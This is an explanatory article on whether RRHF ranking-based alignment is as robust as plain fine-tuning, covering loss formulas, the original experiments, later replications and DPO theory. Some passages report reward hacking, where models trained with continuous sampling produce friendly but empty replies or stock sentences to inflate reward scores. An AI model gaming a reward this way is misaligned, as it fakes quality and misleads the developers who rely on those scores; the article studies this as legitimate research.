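# Robustness of ranking-based alignment compared with plain fine-tuning

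## The two training methods and what robustness means

Alignment is the stage of training in which developers adjust a language model that can already predict text so that its answers suit what people want. In plain fine-tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect good answers and train the model to make them more probable. Ranking-based training uses several answers of differing quality to the same prompt and trains the model to give the better ones higher probability than the worse ones. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a separate reward model to human judgements and then optimizes the language model against it, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO has many settings, and its standard form keeps four models in memory at once, so researchers looked for simpler methods.

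Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) proposed one such replacement, RRHF (Rank Responses to align Human Feedback). An earlier version of their paper called the method "as robust as fine-tuning". The later version says instead that RRHF "can be tuned as easily as fine-tuning", which is a narrower claim because ease of tuning is only one of the things robustness can mean.

### How a model gives an answer a probability

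A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps, which Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, write as

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}).$$

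Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $|y|$ is its length in tokens, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the answer tokens before it. The model is $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the weights that training adjusts.

Training works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Every factor is at most 1, so its logarithm is zero or negative, and each further token either leaves the sum unchanged or lowers it. If a model gives every token a probability of one half, a ten-token answer has a total log-probability of about −6.9 and a twenty-token answer about −13.9, even though the model was equally sure of every token in both. Dividing each total by its length gives about −0.69 for both answers.

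The difference matters when a loss compares two answers. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, point out that when the better answer is also longer, ranking by summed log-probabilities forces the model to inflate the probabilities of long sequences, which raises the risk of degenerate text. Length normalization, which divides the sum by $|y|$, removes the disadvantage of longer answers, but an answer padded with predictable words can then reach a high average.

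### The loss for plain fine-tuning

A loss is a number that training pushes down. For plain fine-tuning on a good answer $y^*$ it is the negative log-probability of that answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=-\sum_{t=1}^{|y^*|}\log\pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x,\,y^*_{<t}).$$

Each token adds its own term, which shrinks as the token's probability grows, and training averages the result over many prompts. The formula doesn't include worse answers. To study the effect of this omission, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a small model, OPT-350M, on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, a collection of dialogues in which people picked the better of two replies. They trained only on the chosen replies but also tracked the log-probability of the rejected ones. It rose along with that of the chosen replies, and some rejected replies ended up more probable than their chosen counterparts.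 Two replies to the same prompt share a topic and a register, so training that raises the probability of one can also raise the other's, and the loss has no term to prevent this.

### From ranking summaries to RRHF

RRHF takes its remedy from text summarization. In *BRIO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) had a conventionally fine-tuned BART model generate candidate summaries of news articles, then checked how often it gave the better of two candidates the higher probability. It did so 54.80 percent of the time, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance. They then ranked the candidates by ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a human-written reference, and added a penalty whenever a worse candidate's length-normalized log-probability was not below a better one's by a required margin, which grew with the gap between their ranks. Trained on this ranking loss alone, the model could still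 score summaries but could no longer write them, so they added back the ordinary fine-tuning loss.

Yuan and colleagues carried this design over to dialogue. For each prompt they gather $k$ answers $y_1,\dots,y_k$, which may come from the model itself, from other models or from people, together with a reward $r_i$ for each. The model's own score for an answer is its length-normalized log-probability,

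$$p_i=\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t}),$$

and the loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}=\sum_{r_i<r_j}\max(0,\;p_i-p_j),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ft}}=-\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(y_{i',t}\mid x,\,y_{i',<t}),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RRHF}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{ft}}.$$

The ranking term runs over every pair in which answer $i$ has a lower reward than answer $j$. The fine-tuning term applies to $y_{i'}$, the answer with the highest reward.

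If three answers, ordered from best to worst, have scores $p$ of −1.2, −0.9 and −1.5, the middle answer is ahead of the best one by 0.3, so that pair adds 0.3 to the loss. The other two pairs are in the right order and add nothing. This shape, flat on one side and sloping on the other, is called a hinge. Yuan and colleagues dropped BRIO's margin because they got good results without it and tuning it took time. They also left the two terms unweighted, after preliminary runs with ranking weights of 10 and 100 gave worse models, although 100 had been the best weight in BRIO's test on news summaries. *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Alignment* (2023) attributes the problem to the slope of the hinge, which pushes a misplaced answer down with full weight however small the error.

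With only one answer per prompt ($k=1$), there are no pairs to rank, and RRHF reduces to plain fine-tuning. The same happens on any prompt whose answers the model already orders correctly. RRHF is therefore fine-tuning on the best available answer, plus a ranking term that drops to zero once the order is right. Any robustness it shows may come partly from the fine-tuning, which makes it harder to attribute to the ranking.

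### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, reached a ranking loss from the other direction, by rearranging the mathematics of RLHF. RLHF seeks the model with the highest expected reward, minus a penalty of $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The reference model is a frozen copy of the starting model, normally one that has already gone through plain fine-tuning. KL divergence measures how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from it, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The exact solution has the form

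$$\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward and $Z(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer. Solving for the reward instead gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Rafailov and colleagues then assume that people choose between answers as the Bradley-Terry model describes. Under that model, the probability that someone prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, with $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Only the difference between the rewards counts. Because $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, it is the same for both answers and cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself, with no reward model:

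$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_w)-h_\theta(y_l)\,]\big),\qquad h_\theta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

In each preference pair, $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. Dividing the model's probability for an answer by the reference model's and taking the logarithm gives the log-ratio $h_\theta(y)$. At the start of training the model equals its reference, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69, for every pair. The loss falls as the chosen answer's log-ratio rises relative to the rejected one's. With a large $\beta$, a small shift in probability is enough to lower the loss, while a small $\beta$ lets the model move further from its reference. Unlike the RRHF hinge, the loss never goes flat, so a correctly ordered pair still contributes some gradient.

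DPO's loss also depends on how training changes each answer's probability, whereas RRHF's ranking loss compares the current probabilities themselves. Suppose training moves a chosen answer from a log-probability of −30 to −29 and a rejected one from −20 to −24. The difference has shifted by 5 in favor of the chosen answer, so the DPO loss has dropped, but the rejected answer is still more probable. The loss would also drop if both log-probabilities fell and the rejected answer's fell further.

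### Relatives of the two losses

Other methods recombine the same parts. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) uses a hinge loss with a fixed margin on summed log-probabilities. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proposes Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which puts DPO's ratios into a squared error. According to *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025), training then aims for a finite gap of $1/(2\lambda)$ between the two log-ratios, where $\lambda$ plays the role of $\beta$. *KTO* (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, 2024) needs no pairs, only a label of desirable or undesirable for each answer. ORPO, by Hong and colleagues, adds to the fine-tuning loss a penalty that grows with the odds of the rejected answer relative to the chosen one. SimPO, by Meng and colleagues, keeps DPO's logistic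 curve but replaces the ratios with average log-probabilities and requires the chosen answer to lead by a margin.

| Method | Reference model | Length normalization | Fine-tuning term |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | none | yes | yes |
| SLiC-HF | none | no | yes |
| DPO | yes | no | no |
| IPO | yes | no | no |
| KTO | yes | no | no |
| ORPO | none | yes | yes |
| SimPO | none | yes | no |

RRHF and ORPO agree on all three features, and DPO, IPO and KTO differ from them on every one. DPO is among the most popular of these methods, but its failures and successes don't necessarily carry over to RRHF.

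The features also determine what keeps the model near its starting point. DPO and its close relatives use the reference model for this. Zhao and colleagues use the fine-tuning term, so they don't need a second copy of the weights. Earlier work on the same approach used a KL penalty instead, which performed about equally well. SimPO's loss has neither a reference model nor a fine-tuning term, so Meng and colleagues rely on a small learning rate, varied preference data and the tendency of large models to keep what they already know.

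Meng and colleagues and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) write the RRHF loss with an adjustable weight $\lambda$ on the fine-tuning term. The original loss has no such weight, so anyone who tunes $\lambda$ is testing a slightly different method from the one that Yuan and colleagues called easy to tune.

### Meanings of "robust"

Robustness describes how much a method's results vary, not how good they are on average. Quality is usually measured by win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. A method with win rates of 60, 61 and 62 percent in three settings is more robust than one with 50, 70 and 80 percent, even though the second has the higher mean. A method is "as robust as fine-tuning" if its results vary no more than fine-tuning's when some condition changes, and the claim is incomplete unless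 that condition is specified.

Yuan and colleagues mostly meant robustness to hyperparameters, the settings a developer fixes before training, such as the learning rate, the number of passes over the data or $\beta$. Their evidence was that RRHF converged under the settings they used for fine-tuning. Rafailov and colleagues similarly claimed that DPO needs no significant tuning. A year later, Meng and colleagues compared DPO, RRHF and seven other methods and said tuning was crucial to getting the best results from all of them. Having fewer hyperparameters saves effort, but a method with only two can still be very sensitive to both.

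Random seeds are another source of variation. The seed fixes the order of the training examples and other chance events, so two runs with identical settings but different seeds produce different models. Yuan and colleagues ran one configuration three times and got similar scores, which is some evidence that the seed has little effect on scores, at least for that configuration.

Whether a training procedure works can also depend on model size. Zhao and colleagues trained versions of the T5 model to judge summaries and report that the smaller ones did not converge reliably, while the version with 11 billion parameters did. Their experiment concerned the judge, not the model that wrote the summaries.

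When the same group trained instead on human-ranked summaries written by other models, the loss fell as expected, but the model's summaries kept getting longer and never reached a stable length. Training converged when they used ranked samples from their own model.

For someone about to release a model, the worst case may matter more than any of these averages. Hong and colleagues gave Llama-2 7B one epoch of plain fine-tuning, then trained a second version with three additional epochs of DPO. They could not evaluate the output of either model. The baseline in "as robust as fine-tuning" can therefore fail badly too.

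### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison of two losses trains both on the same prompts, with answers from the same source, tunes both with equal effort, and repeats every run with several seeds. Few experiments meet all of these conditions, and the omissions tend to favour the ranking method.

Zhao and colleagues show how much the source of the training answers can matter. On a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, they used a ranking model to count how often a system's summary beat the human-written reference. Their fine-tuned model won 44.96 percent of the time. When they sampled eight summaries per post, kept the one that the ranking model placed first, and continued plain fine-tuning on those, the win rate rose to 65.43 percent. SLiC-HF, trained on ranked samples from the original fine-tuned model, won 85.51 percent. About half of its 41-point lead over that model therefore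 came from better training answers, which fine-tuning can use as well, and not from the ranking loss.

The same condition applies to whether the answers are on-policy or off-policy. On-policy answers are sampled from the model being trained, and off-policy answers come from other models or from people. If only one of the two losses uses on-policy answers, the experiment compares the data as much as the losses.

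In published tables, the SFT row often reports the model that the ranking methods started from, not a competing method. In one set of experiments, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on the UltraChat dataset, then trained the result further with each ranking method on another dataset, UltraFeedback. After a correction for answer length, the fine-tuned model had a win rate of 8.4 percent, compared with 11.6 for RRHF and 15.1 for DPO. These figures measure what the second stage of training added, but not how well plain fine-tuning on the chosen UltraFeedback answers would have done.

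Equal tuning effort is hard to arrange because each ranking loss tends to have settings that fine-tuning lacks. Comparing the best of ten values of $\beta$ with a single fine-tuning run at default settings favors the ranking method, while running DPO at one untested $\beta$ puts it at a disadvantage. Robustness claims are about the spread of results over the whole search, so the best run is the wrong thing to report.

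Random seeds matter because the differences between methods are often small. AlpacaEval 2, a common benchmark, has 805 questions. At a raw win rate near 50 percent, the choice of questions alone gives a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. Variation between training runs adds to this error, so a two-point lead based on one run per method could be due to chance.

### Human rankings and their substitutes

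The target of all these methods is human preference, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues define as the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers one answer to the other. Each recorded label is a single draw from that distribution, and people differ. When Yuan and colleagues asked annotators to mark pairs of answers as a win, a loss or a tie, two annotators agreed on 57.7 percent of pairs and gave opposite marks on 15.6 percent.

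Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so most experiments use a substitute. BRIO used word overlap. Yuan and colleagues took their rewards from a reward model that agreed with the human choice on 68.49 percent of test pairs, where guessing would give 50 percent. Zhao and colleagues' ranking model reached 73.23 percent. Meng and colleagues used a model to pick the chosen and rejected answers in some experiments, and used GPT-4 models to judge the results.

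The most serious limit appears when the same reward model ranks the training answers and scores the finished system, as in the main RRHF experiments. A language model that learns the reward model's mistakes then scores higher for them. Yuan and colleagues chose this setup to compare RRHF with PPO, which is a fair comparison because both methods train on the same rewards. The setup is much less fair to a model fine-tuned on the replies that people chose, because that model was trained without the reward model. In one variant of RRHF, the reward rose steeply while the model produced friendly replies with no content.

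Substitutes for human raters also hide the noise that comes from disagreement. A fixed reward model always gives the same pair of answers the same scores, while two people may rank them differently, so a method that holds up well under consistent artificial rankings may do worse on real ones. Length also distorts comparisons. AlpacaEval 2 publishes a length-controlled win rate to offset differences in verbosity, and SLiC-HF's summaries in the comparison above averaged 37.5 words, against 28.3 for the model with continued fine-tuning.

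The substitutes still have some value. Zhao and colleagues checked their ranking model's results by showing crowd workers 100 examples, each with the reference summary alongside summaries from three systems. The workers picked the SLiC-HF summary as the best 73 percent of the time and the one from continued fine-tuning 5 percent of the time. SLiC-HF also stayed ahead when the researchers compared summaries of similar length.

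## The 2023 experiments behind the claim

In the first abstract of the RRHF paper, Yuan and colleagues claimed that their method aligns a model's output probabilities with human preferences "as robust as fine-tuning". In the abstract for the version at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, they dropped the comparison with fine-tuning and wrote that RRHF aligns models "robustly without complex hyperparameter tuning". In both abstracts they criticize PPO for its sensitivity to hyperparameters, so the later wording reads most naturally as a comparison with PPO. In the conclusion of the early version, they had already made a narrower claim, that RRHF can be tuned "as easily as fine-tuning".

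### Models, data and scoring

Yuan and colleagues started from three models with 7 billion parameters each. LLaMA is a base model trained only to predict text, and Alpaca is LLaMA fine-tuned on instructions. The researchers made the third model, Alpaca-sft, by fine-tuning Alpaca again on the chosen replies in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset.

For each prompt, the researchers collected six answers, four from the starting model and two from the dataset (the chosen and the rejected reply). The model's answers came from beam search, which keeps several partial answers at each step and extends the most probable ones. Ordinary beam search tends to return near-copies of one answer, so the researchers also tried diverse beam search, which penalizes overlap between candidates. All sampling took place before training, and a public reward model trained on the same human preferences scored the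 results.

They trained for three epochs, or passes over the data, in batches of 64 prompts. The learning rate rose to 0.00002 and then fell linearly to zero. These were their default settings for fine-tuning, and they reported that "everything works well" with them. For the PPO baseline, they mostly used settings from the open-source library trlX for a different model with 6 billion parameters. The experiments therefore don't measure how sensitive PPO is to its settings.

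The main result is the average reward of a model's replies to test prompts. The reward scale has no natural zero, so only differences matter. The replies that people chose averaged −1.24 and the ones they rejected averaged −1.48. This gap of 0.24 gives a rough scale for the scores below.

| Starting model | Before training | PPO | RRHF, beam search | RRHF, diverse beam search | RRHF, dataset pairs only |
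|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | −1.89 | −1.62 | −1.27 | −1.34 | −1.31 |
| Alpaca | −1.18 | −1.03 | −1.03 | −1.02 | −1.31 |
| Alpaca-sft | −1.46 | −1.25 | −1.14 | −1.19 | −1.31 |

### Repeat runs and the effect of the ranking loss

The three repeated runs, which started from Alpaca, scored −1.01, −1.02 and −1.05. Their standard deviation is about 0.02, which is only a rough estimate from three runs but is less than a tenth of the gap between chosen and rejected human replies. PPO's −1.03 is within their range, which fits the claim that the two methods perform about equally well. Yuan and colleagues didn't report the spread of repeated fine-tuning runs, which is needed to test the claim about fine-tuning.

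The closest test to a fair comparison with fine-tuning removed the ranking loss from RRHF, leaving plain fine-tuning on whichever of the six answers had the highest reward. With answers from ordinary beam search, this raised Alpaca's reward from −1.18 to −1.14, while full RRHF raised it to −1.03. The prompts, answers and schedule were the same, so the ranking loss accounts for 0.11 of the total gain of 0.15. If these runs vary as little as the three repeats, that difference is too large to be chance.

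The ranking loss didn't make the text harder to predict either. Yuan and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is high when a separate model, here GPT-2 medium, predicts the text poorly. Perplexity was 14.37 with the ranking loss and 14.74 without it. These results are good evidence that ranking helped at one setting but weaker evidence of robustness, because the researchers compared the two losses at only one learning rate and one training length.

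The loss curves also don't show whether a fourth epoch or a higher learning rate would have caused over-optimization, in which the training objective keeps improving while the answers get worse. The loss leveled off and the average reward peaked in the third epoch, but the learning rate was approaching zero by then, and a model hardly changes when the rate is that low, whatever its loss function.

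RRHF had a clear effect on output probabilities, the measure mentioned in the first abstract. Before training, Alpaca gave the human-chosen reply a higher length-normalized log-probability than the rejected one in 45.13 percent of test pairs, which is worse than guessing. The figure was 61.75 percent after RRHF and 46.03 percent after PPO. The reward model's figure was 68.49 percent, so the language model trained with RRHF picked up much of the reward model's ability to rank. The published comparison omits Alpaca-sft, the only model that would show how fine-tuning on chosen replies affects this measure.

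Human annotators compared RRHF's replies with others in sets of 100 pairs. RRHF beat the dataset's chosen replies in 60 pairs and lost in 8. It beat PPO in 28 pairs, lost in 20 and tied in 52, a lead small enough to be due to chance. These judgements matter because they don't depend on the reward model, but none of them compared RRHF with a fine-tuned model.

### Wombat

Yuan and colleagues also trained a general assistant, Wombat, without the Helpful and Harmless data. They took the 52,000 prompts used to train Alpaca and collected five answers to each, two from ChatGPT and one each from text-davinci-003 (an earlier OpenAI model), LLaMA and Alpaca. ChatGPT then rated every answer from 1 to 5 for relevance, correctness, coherence and safety, and these ratings were added up to give the reward. About 46,000 prompts had usable scores. Training started from Alpaca and took a few hours on eight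 GPUs.

Wombat, which was trained with RRHF, did better than Alpaca in a later comparison. So RRHF worked with a second set of prompts and a very different source of rewards, which counts in favor of its robustness. Part of the improvement probably came from the answers, because two of the five were ChatGPT's and plain fine-tuning could have used those too.

Wombat's published samples are uneven in quality. The model explained fluently what a wombat is but said the animal lives in New Zealand, where there are no wild wombats. When asked to help a six-year-old work out 6+7 without giving the answer, it gave the answer in its second sentence.

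### Dependence on the training answers

When Yuan and colleagues left out the sampled answers and trained only on the dataset's pairs, all three models finished at −1.31, although they had started up to 0.71 apart. In this setup, the result depended on the data and not on the choice of starting model.

Alpaca's score, though, fell from −1.18 before any RRHF training to −1.31 after it. The loss trains a model to copy the better answer in each pair, and the better answers in the training pairs averaged −1.28, close to where all three models ended up. Alpaca's own replies already earned more reward than the ones people had chosen, so learning from the dataset moved it toward lower-reward text.

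Alpaca-sft, which was fine-tuned on chosen replies alone, scored −1.46. On this evidence, RRHF lowered Alpaca's score by 0.13 and plain fine-tuning lowered it by 0.28, which supports the original claim and even goes beyond it. But the two models were trained on different releases of the dataset, so the loss was not the only difference between them. The reward model that scored both had also selected the answers RRHF trained on, while people had chosen Alpaca-sft's.

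In the other experiments too, the trained model's reward usually came close to the average reward of the best training answer per prompt. With diverse beam search, Alpaca's best answers averaged −0.95 and the trained model scored −1.02. For LLaMA, the figures were −1.27 and −1.34. Yuan and colleagues concluded that RRHF learns to give in one attempt roughly what someone would get by sampling several answers and keeping the best. Such a method can give consistent results on fixed data and still vary a great deal when the data change, which later researchers have studied with other ranking losses.

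The clearest sign of instability was in LLaMA, whose perplexity rose from 20.78 before training to 67.12 with diverse beam search but fell to 17.03 with ordinary beam search. The rewards were −1.34 and −1.27, so changing how the training answers were sampled altered the perplexity about fourfold but the reward only a little. Alpaca's perplexity barely changed, at 14.75 and 14.37. Yuan and colleagues suggested that the cause was LLaMA's lack of instruction tuning. If so, some of RRHF's stability comes from earlier fine-tuning, and "as robust as fine-tuning" would hold only for models that have already had some.

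### Sampling during training

Yuan and colleagues kept the training answers fixed in the main experiments, but they also tried refreshing them between rounds. They trained Alpaca for three epochs, sampled new answers from the resulting model and trained again. The reward rose from −1.02 in the first round to −0.96 in the second and −0.94 in the third. Training remained stable, but the gains shrank. The best training answers improved faster than the model did, and the gap between them grew from 0.07 in the first round to 0.29 in the third. Annotators saw little difference between the first two rounds, with 92 ties and 8 wins for the second.

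Yuan and colleagues had warned in the early version of their paper that sampling continuously from the model during training would be very unstable if the model found bad answers with high rewards. When they tried it, the model settled on friendly, empty replies, and the average reward jumped to 0.34, 1.58 above the average for the replies people had chosen.

RRHF's structure helps explain the failure. Its fine-tuning term trains the model on the best answer, which keeps the model close to text that existed before training if the answers are fixed. With continuous sampling, the model has just written that answer itself, so the term no longer keeps it close to any fixed text, and RRHF has no reference model to do this instead. Plain fine-tuning on a fixed dataset can't fail in this way because its targets never change.

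A smaller test on film reviews had a similar outcome. A fine-tuned GPT-2 was trained to continue the opening of a review in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the reward model. Continuous sampling raised its score from 0.539 to 0.990, but it did so by recommending the film in the same stock sentences whatever the opening said. Perplexity stayed at about 32 and did not reveal the repetition, because stock sentences are easy to predict. Adding a KL penalty to the reward held the score to 0.635. The penalty is also an extra setting to tune, and Yuan and colleagues had counted the lack of a KL penalty among RRHF's advantages over PPO.

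### The weight of the fine-tuning term

RRHF adds its ranking and fine-tuning losses without weights, but their balance still depends on whether the fine-tuning loss is summed or averaged over tokens. In Yuan and colleagues' published formula, the fine-tuning term sums the log-probabilities of the best answer's tokens, while the ranking term uses scores averaged over tokens. Training software commonly averages the fine-tuning loss too, which changes the balance by a factor equal to the answer's length.

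If the best answer has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −1, its fine-tuning loss is 100 when summed over tokens and 1 when averaged. Six answers form 15 pairs, and if the model had every pair in the wrong order by 0.3, the ranking loss would be 4.5. The summed fine-tuning loss would then be about 22 times as large as the ranking loss, and the averaged one less than a quarter of it. Summing also makes the fine-tuning gradient 100 times larger relative to the ranking gradient, which changes how much each loss influences the weights.

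How to interpret the failure of ranking weights of 10 and 100 depends on whether the code that Yuan and colleagues used summed or averaged the fine-tuning loss. If it summed the loss, as the formula does, a weight of 100 would put the ranking loss at 450 and the fine-tuning loss at 100 in this example. RRHF would then be rather fragile, since it would fail even when the ranking loss was only a few times larger. If the code averaged the loss, the fine-tuning loss would be 1 and hardly any fine-tuning would remain. The failure would then mean only that RRHF needs some fine-tuning to work, as Liu and colleagues had already found with BRIO. Anyone who reruns RRHF should check which version the code uses before comparing weights with published ones.

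### Untested conditions and later experiments

The 2023 experiments never varied model size on a fixed task. All the dialogue models had 7 billion parameters, and the much smaller GPT-2 appeared only in the test on film reviews. Yuan and colleagues also didn't corrupt any rankings to see how much label noise RRHF could tolerate. Most importantly for a claim about tuning, they never ran RRHF and fine-tuning over the same range of learning rates and training lengths to compare how widely the results spread.

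Other researchers soon tried RRHF on a harder task. In *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Alignment*, a team from Peking University, Tencent and the University of Hong Kong trained four LLaMA and Llama 2 models, with 7 or 13 billion parameters, on ranked solutions to school math problems from the GSM8K dataset. Models trained with plain fine-tuning solved 24.83 percent of the test problems on average, while those trained with RRHF solved 10.00 percent and did worse in all four cases.

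The researchers repeated each run with three seeds. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA reached 20.82 percent accuracy after fine-tuning (standard deviation 0.71) and 7.51 percent after RRHF (standard deviation 0.56). RRHF was about as repeatable as fine-tuning, so it was robust in the narrow sense of giving consistent results across seeds. But it did badly when the task changed from dialogue to mathematics, solving roughly a third as many problems as fine-tuning.

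RRHF had still taught the model to rank. On the training questions, it gave correct solutions a higher probability than incorrect ones 87.44 percent of the time, up from 68.72 percent after fine-tuning. *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Alignment* attributes the harm to pushing down the probability of solutions that were imperfect but still mostly sensible text. To test this, the researchers blocked the gradient through the worse solution's score, so that the ranking loss could only raise the better one's. Accuracy rose from 7.51 to 25.53 percent, above plain fine-tuning. The researchers were promoting their own method, which has the same kind of safeguard, so they had little reason to tune the original RRHF carefully. Even so, if RRHF needed no more care than fine-tuning, it would be unlikely to score 13 points lower at the default settings.

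A more recent experiment comes close to testing label noise. In *Learning from Saturated Data*, Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small current model, on questions it had answered correctly in all eight attempts, so the rankings ordered correct solutions by quality. They used a variant of RRHF that gives more weight to a pair ranked in the wrong order when the two quality scores differ more.

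On long chains of additions and subtractions, the untrained model got 10.63 percent right and plain fine-tuning raised this to 19.38 percent. The RRHF variant reached 29.25 percent when it ranked solutions by entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty at each token, and preferred the more certain ones. The source of the ranking made a much larger difference on GSM8K, where the untrained model scored 67.83 percent and plain fine-tuning 68.10 percent.

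| Source of the ranking | RRHF variant | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| A larger model, Qwen3-30B | 70.29 | 75.52 |
| Low entropy | 70.50 | 71.17 |
| Random order | 64.57 | 67.74 |
| The model's own judgement | 55.43 | 69.34 |

With a random order, the RRHF variant scored 3.5 points below plain fine-tuning, even though every solution it trained on was correct. Using the model's own judgements lowered its score by almost 13 points, which was worse than random because those judgements tended to contradict the larger model's. DPO's score barely changed with random rankings and rose slightly with the model's own. Hiss and colleagues suggest that DPO's reference model limits the damage, and that RRHF suffers more because it fits the order of all eight solutions, not just the best and worst.

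The GSM8K runs gave the ranking loss a weight of 0.1, a tenth of its weight in the original method, so a heavy ranking term is unlikely to explain the poor result. Plain fine-tuning is the safer choice when nobody has checked the source of the rankings, because it doesn't use them. The experiment covers one small model, and Hiss and colleagues report only the best configuration they found for each method, so we don't know how much the results vary across settings.

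## What theory predicts about stability

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios, so it can stay the same or fall even when both answers in a pair become less likely and other answers become more likely. The fine-tuning loss, by contrast, rises whenever the chosen answer becomes less likely. Most theoretical predictions about the stability of the two methods start from this difference.

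### How the DPO loss can fall while the chosen answer becomes rarer

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, each one token long. The preference pair covers two of them, and the third, the unlisted answer, is not in the training data. The table compares the reference model with two models that training might produce.

| | Reference model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of chosen answer | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.476 |
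| Probability of rejected answer | 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.024 |
| Probability of unlisted answer | 0.5 | 0.979 | 0.500 |
| DPO loss (β = 1) | 0.693 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Fine-tuning loss | 1.61 | 3.91 | 0.74 |
| RRHF loss | 2.01 | 3.91 | 0.74 |

In model A, the chosen answer is ten times less probable than before and the rejected one three hundred times less probable. Their log-ratios are −2.30 and −5.70, so the gap is 3.40 and the DPO loss is $\log(1+e^{-3.40})$, or 0.033. Model B has the same gap and therefore the same loss, but it gives the chosen answer almost half the time, while model A gives the unlisted answer 98 percent of the time. The fine-tuning loss differs between them, more than doubling for model A and halving for model B.

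Under RRHF, the reference model has a ranking loss of 0.405, because it prefers the rejected answer, and a fine-tuning loss of 1.609. Both trained models rank the answers correctly, so their ranking loss is zero and only the fine-tuning loss remains. The total loss rises from 2.01 to 3.91 in model A, so RRHF's fine-tuning term penalizes the collapse.

This protection weakens as the weight of the ranking loss increases. The fine-tuning loss can't exceed the total loss, so any model with a total below the initial 2.01 must give the chosen answer a probability of at least 0.13. With a ranking weight of 10, the initial total would be 5.66 and the minimum probability only 0.003. This may help explain why Yuan and colleagues got worse models with large ranking weights. The limit applies only to the average over all prompts, so the probability of the chosen answer to one prompt can fall further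 if others improve.

The DPO loss allows the outcome in this example, but gradient descent wouldn't necessarily lead to it. If training could adjust the scores of these three answers independently, DPO would raise the chosen answer's probability at every step. A collapse like model A's requires longer answers or weights that several answers share, and real language models both produce longer answers and share weights across them.

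### Proposition 1 and answers outside the data

The reference model is supposed to rule out results like model A. Liu and colleagues, in their survey of DPO, say the reference model implicitly builds the KL constraint into the loss. But Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that DPO enforces the constraint only at the optimal solution, not during training.

With finite data, even the optimum of the loss may not determine how the model behaves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studies losses that apply a convex function to β times the gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers. DPO and IPO both have this form. The paper represents the dataset as a matrix $Q$ with one row per comparison and one column for every possible prompt-answer pair. Each row has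 +1 in the column of the chosen answer, −1 in the column of the rejected one and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying $Q$ by the vector of log-ratios gives the gaps, and the loss depends only on these gaps.

The paper's Proposition 1 has two conditions that together imply the loss has infinitely many minima that assign probability to answers missing from the data. First, it must be possible to change the log-probabilities of answers in the data, and only those, without changing any gap. This means the null space of $Q$ and the span of the answers in the data must share a nonzero vector. Second, every prompt must have at least one possible answer that is missing from the data.

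The proof starts from any minimum and applies a change of the first kind that lowers the probability of at least one listed answer. The loss stays the same, but the probabilities no longer add up to 1. Raising the probabilities of unlisted answers makes up the difference without changing the loss, because no comparison includes them.

Rafailov and colleagues illustrate the result with one prompt, three answers and two contradictory labels, with $y_1$ preferred to $y_2$ in one and the reverse in the other. If the reference model gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest when the trained model does too. The probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) meet this condition, but so do (0.001, 0.001, 0.998), and the third answer's probability can approach 1. Plain fine-tuning on the two preferred answers has only one minimum, at (0.5, 0.5, 0).

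A single consistent pair is enough to satisfy the first condition, because adding the same constant to both log-probabilities never changes their difference. Rafailov and colleagues call this condition the harder one to satisfy and suggest that contradictory labels can satisfy it. Such labels are not needed for that, but they are useful because they give the DPO loss a minimum at a finite gap, whereas with one consistent label the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

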